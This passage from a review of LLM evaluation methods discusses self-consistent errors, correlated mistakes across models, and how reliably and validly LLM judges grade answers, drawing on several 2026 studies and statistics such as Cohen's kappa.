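Confident errors were still a minority, about 13% of all errors for the post-trained Qwen3-8B. Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the original models but only 0.51 on the post-trained ones. Post-training cannot fully explain this drop, because Farquhar and colleagues also tested post-trained models, and semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 on those.

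Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of this on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. He sampled eight answers to each problem and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to it match:

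C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. If four of the six wrong answers are "12" and the other two differ from it and from each other, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4.

Reasoning raised average C for both models on all five sets of problems. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement still predicted correctness well, with an AUROC on MATH-500 of 0.92 for the smaller model and 0.94 for the larger one, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 without reasoning.

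Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement was a much weaker signal of correctness on GPQA Diamond. He analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The largest model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so high agreement hardly improved the odds of a correct answer. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those.

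Ding repeated the test on three of Anthropic's Claude models, using 48 of the questions and sampling each one ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. With so few questions, the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Opus's repeated errors covered about 15 questions, so they were not limited to one or two cases.

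Some of this agreement reflects an option's position in the list. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Fifty samples with the options in one fixed order cannot reveal this. The most common answer may also change when the sampling is repeated. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared pairs of 50-sample batches from GPT-4.1 mini and found that the most common answer differed for 40% of GPQA questions and 82% of competition mathematics problems. The batches came from different parts of an experiment, which may account for some of the changes.

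*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on written rules with nested exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrongly found a 59-year-old veteran ineligible in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 correctly found the veteran eligible each time. Three runs are weak evidence that a model always makes the same error, because a model that is wrong 70% of the time would be wrong in all three runs about 34% of the time. Several of the study's other results did not recur when the researchers repeated the tests with the same prompts six weeks later.

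More consistent models may be worse in some respects. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something with a stated property, such as an example of a medical concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. Models that more often judged that it did also reproduced more of a set of mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on a medical exam.

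The pattern held across models, but within a single model, knowing which concepts it handled consistently did not help predict where it would make mistakes. With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the result. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that their measure does not fully separate consistency from a tendency to answer "yes", which would make a model look consistent whatever it had produced.

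### Checking with a second model

A second model may not share the first one's errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this to improve error detection. They had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's internal activity, and combined that probe's score with the score from a probe on the first model. This raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.792 to 0.866.

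This detector also depends on labels, because both probes were trained on answers marked right or wrong. The best detector in the table that used no labels reached 0.633 on the same errors, and most of the improvement from there to 0.866 came with the first probe, before the second model was added. The experiment does not show how well a second model would do without labelled answers.

The size of the second model also matters. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model reached 0.825, and one on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874. Combining the two raised this only to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination gave no weight to the first model's probe. Probes on two models with only 3 billion parameters did slightly worse alone than the first model's probe, but adding either one to it still raised the result from 0.825, to 0.836 and 0.845 respectively.

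The 9.6% overlap comes from one pair of models, and other studies have found far more shared error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same option, and that more accurate models do so more often. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

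The two figures have different denominators. Tan and colleagues divide by all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model answered correctly. If the second model were wrong on 20% of those questions and repeated the first model's answer on half of the ones it got wrong, the overlap would be 10% by their measure and 50% among questions both models got wrong. Multiple-choice questions also make matches more likely, since two models picking at random from three wrong options would match a third of the time.

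Shared errors limit the accuracy of a vote between models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A user without labels could not switch to the best model, because identifying it requires labels.

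A panel of models from different families does better on some subjects. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four such models never all gave the same wrong answer on 530 mathematics problems, but did so on 6 of 198 GPQA questions, all six in chemistry or physics. The paper classifies four of the six as genuine errors that follow from a shared convention or assumption. Even one of those four is debatable, because every model gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole and the reference label, 11.44 kilojoules per gram, is the same quantity in other units.

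Ding found more overlap between GPT-4.1 and the Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Their general preferences for particular letters would have produced about five matches. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were wrong on six of 46 questions. Ding suspects that a few GPQA questions are ambiguous or mislabelled, so on some of these the models may be right and the reference label wrong. A chemist or physicist could determine which by working through the questions, but asking a fifth model would not settle it.

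## Do graders that agree with themselves and each other grade correctly?

Counting a language model's errors requires marking its answers, and developers often give this job to another language model, known as a judge. A judge is a learned classifier whose input is a question with one or more answers. Its label may be "right" or "wrong", a score from 1 to 5, or the better of two answers. People usually provide the reference labels for validating a judge. A judge's consistent errors affect every evaluation that relies on it.

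Psychologists faced the same problem when they tested people. They call a test reliable if its scores are repeatable, and valid if the scores measure what they are meant to measure. Measuring someone's head with a tape gives nearly the same circumference every week, so it is reliable, but it is not a valid test of intelligence.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders can agree often by luck. If each passes 90% of answers at random, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

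κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such graders who agreed on 85% of answers would have a kappa of only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of graders and to ordered scores.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but also the most biased by the order of the answers. When the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it favoured the same position about 69% of the time, instead of 50%. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, it was right 64.5% of the time (κ = 0.29). Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable, at 0.98, and was right 96.4% of the time (κ = 0.84). All the judges ran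 at a temperature of zero, which made them likely to repeat their verdicts whatever the quality of those verdicts.

Norman and colleagues also report that on another benchmark, MT-Bench, a judge that matches people's preferences 85% of the time has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which cannot fully explain it, because 85% agreement on three equally common labels (A, B and tie) would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, and the kappa probably includes them.

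### The square-root limit

Classical test theory describes each score X as T + E, where T is the average score the judge would give the same answer over infinitely many runs and E is the random error in one run. T is known as the "true score", although it may be far from the correct grade. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. It equals the correlation between two runs whose errors are independent and have equal variance, because such runs share only T.

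Let Y be the correct grade, measured perfectly. If E is uncorrelated with Y, then X and Y vary together only through T, so

corr(X, Y) = cov(T, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y) = corr(T, Y) × (σ_T / σ_X) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

Here σ is a standard deviation. No correlation exceeds 1, so the judge's correlation with the correct grade is at most the square root of its reliability. A reliability of 0.81 permits a correlation of up to 0.9 but doesn't guarantee any correlation. A judge that scored essays by their length could have a reliability of 0.81 and a correlation of zero, if length were unrelated to quality.

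Averaging n runs raises the reliability from r to nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). Averaging four runs would raise a reliability of 0.81 to 0.94 and the limit to 0.97. But if T correlated only 0.3 with the correct grade, the judge's correlation with the correct grade would rise from 0.27 to 0.29.

### When the reliability figure describes the test

A low score on some popular reliability statistics does not rule out a good judge, even though the limit suggests it should, as Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on each answer's ten checklist points was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points each answer contained, and 180 of its outputs were usable.

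The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, estimates reliability from a single run by measuring how strongly the ten points vary together across answers. It was 0.52 for the judge's verdicts. With that value, the square-root limit would cap the judge's correlation with the correct totals at 0.72, but the actual correlation was 0.92. The correct verdicts also had a KR-20 of 0.52.

KR-20 treats the ten points as a sample from a larger set and counts differences between them as error. An answer that contains point 3 but not point 4 adds to this "error" even when the judge marks both correctly. The correct total, Y, counts the same two points, so the error correlates with Y and the derivation no longer holds. In Zhu's answers, the average correlation between points was only r = 0.098. With n = 10, the averaging formula gives 0.52 without using any of the judge's verdicts.

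In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Two other statistics were also misleading. With a pass mark of five points, the judge made the right pass-or-fail decision 92.8% of the time, but the dependability index Φ(λ) was 0.60 and the Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimate was 0.81. Both were even lower, at 0.54 and 0.78, when calculated from the correct verdicts.

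Comparing the judge with the correct labels was more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present. Zhu tested only one judge, on artificial answers, but the argument about what these statistics measure does not depend on the judge.

The square-root limit still holds when we measure reliability by rerunning the judge independently on the same answers. T then includes everything the judge does the same way every time, so the remaining error cannot correlate with the correct grade.

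### Invariance and sensitivity

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure two properties of a judge. Invariance, S, is the share of irrelevant edits after which the judge keeps its verdict. Sensitivity, R, is the share of relevant edits after which it changes its verdict.

They prove that neither property limits the other. For any s and r between 0 and 1, a judge can keep its verdict after an irrelevant edit with probability s and change it after a relevant edit with probability r, because the two rules apply to different edits. A constant classifier, which always gives the same verdict, has S = 1 and R = 0. The proof does not show that the two properties are unrelated in the judges people use, which would have to be tested by experiment.

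In the experiment, judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Relevant edits widened a claim's scope, for example by changing "some" to "all", or made the claim stronger, for example by deleting "may". Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, word order or level of formality. Three people labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. Chen and colleagues kept only the pairs where the majority confirmed the intended effect, 246 with relevant edits and 96 with irrelevant ones. They asked seven judges for numerical grades, then set each judge's cut-off so that its invariance was at least 90%.

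| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Same grade when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 44.7% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 30.9% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% | 68% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% | 97% |

On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9% of relevant ones. They detected 38% of the changes in scope and 26% of the changes in strength. They detected the deletion of a hedge such as "may" least often, at 21%.

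Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least repeatable judge and the most sensitive to relevant changes. Haiku changed its verdict after only 8% of irrelevant edits, so random variation can't explain most of its sensitivity. Someone who chose a judge by repeatability would have picked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which missed more of the relevant changes.

These were mostly small, inexpensive models, so larger ones may do better. The high cut-offs for invariance also reduced sensitivity, especially for judges that used only a few different grades. R counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction.

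Comparing a judge with human labels may not reveal poor sensitivity. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs only on features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of letters, and the programs predicted 67.4% of people's choices between answers on MT-Bench. On RewardBench, another set of answer pairs, always choosing the shorter answer would match the labels 59.7% of the time. A judge could therefore agree with such labels fairly often without assessing what the answers say.

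### Agreement between judges

Using several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

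effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

The effective number of independent votes for these three judges is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. It measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how accurate the majority is. Adding eight other models, five of them much weaker, raised the effective number to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. On 300 pairs about safety, the larger panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Both differences are small for samples of this size.

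Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that graders share. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on 50 items. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5, for instance, was too lenient by that clinician's standard on 16 items and too strict on one. The judges were closer to the more lenient clinician, so part of the gap reflects disagreement between the clinicians.

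In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated how comprehensive each step of GPT-5.4's reasoning was compared with the court's. The LLM judges agreed with one another more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but their ratings correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

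The students' low agreement makes that conclusion less certain, because their average is the reference. But they did not often disagree sharply, since 87% of their ratings were within one point of each other. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, and when the work being rated varies little in quality, even small differences between raters lead to a low alpha.

If one student's ratings have a reliability of 0.09, the averaging formula gives a reliability of 0.23 for the average of three students' ratings. The square-root limit also applies to an imperfect reference, so even a judge that perfectly captured what the students' ratings had in common would correlate with their average at only about √0.23 = 0.48. Compared with that limit, GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is fairly good and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still poor. This calculation is rough because alpha only approximates the reliability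 in the formula, and with so few cases the true limit could be well above or below 0.48.

The judges' agreement with each other was modest, and on a second criterion, conciseness, their alpha was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11. But the judges and the students ranked the three sets of instructions given to GPT-5.4 in the same order, so the judges would have served as well as the students for choosing the best set. The study gives much less support for using the judges to score individual steps.

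### Replacing the judge

A model's score can change when developers switch to a new judge, even if the model's answers stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this effect on four datasets with human reference labels. It compared Qwen3 judges with between 1.7 billion and 32 billion weights, four successive releases of MiniMax M2, and two models from other developers.

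No judge was best on every dataset. The largest Qwen3 judge was more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs (67.8% versus 46.3%), but slightly less accurate on PandaLM, a broader set (76.9% versus 77.9%). Yang and colleagues also compared each model with the next in its series. After correcting for 18 comparisons, they found a statistically significant improvement only between the models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and only on two of the four datasets. The other steps may have made differences too small for these tests to detect.

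Better judges were usually less biased on LLMBar. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and 14.7% of those from the newest MiniMax release.

Taking more votes from the same judge was a poor alternative to replacing it. When Yang and colleagues sampled several votes from each Qwen3 judge, the correlation between the votes' errors was 0.94 to 0.97. On LLMBar, where choosing at random would be right about half the time, the smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five.

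Developers who replace a judge should therefore regrade the old answers with the new judge before comparing scores, so they can tell whether a difference comes from the answers or from the change of judge.

### Adding a human audit

Some judges have agreed well with people. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the kappa between judges and a panel of five experts was 0.77 to 0.84 on three tasks, within the range of agreement among the experts.

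Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, measured agreement between two judges, then audited it. They tested whether 16 language models would help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing results. They worded each request four ways, from overt to covert, and added a benign version of each scenario. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each response was a refusal. The two judges agreed on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses, with a kappa of 0.94.

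Three people then independently labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, 200 for each wording. GPT-5.5 matched the majority label on 90.8% of the sample (κ = 0.86) and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5% (κ = 0.87). Pairs of people agreed with each other about as well (κ = 0.85 to 0.89), so the human labels were a much firmer reference here than in the court study. The audit also showed where the judges' agreement with each other was misleading.

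| Wording of the request | Judges agree with each other | GPT-5.5 matches human majority | Claude Opus 4.7 matches human majority | All three people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 96.3% | 87.5% | 88.2% | 79.5% |
| Overt | 96.9% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| Covert | 92.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| Most covert | 96.7% | 96.5% | 97.4% | 94.0% |
| Benign | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |

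On covert requests, the judges agreed with each other 92.4% of the time but matched the human majority only about 77% of the time. People found these responses hard to classify, so some of the mismatches may be matters of opinion.

The audit can be used to check which of the benchmark's results could be due to judging errors. By GPT-5.5's grading, models refused 79.4% of the most overt requests and 28.3% of the most covert ones. If the human majority is right and every mismatch in the sample exaggerated this difference, the rates would be about 67% and 32%, which is still a large gap. For the two intermediate wordings, the refusal rates were 55.5% (overt) and 45.4% (covert). Mismatches affected 7% of the overt responses and 22% of the covert ones, enough to reverse this 10-point difference if most of them exaggerated it.
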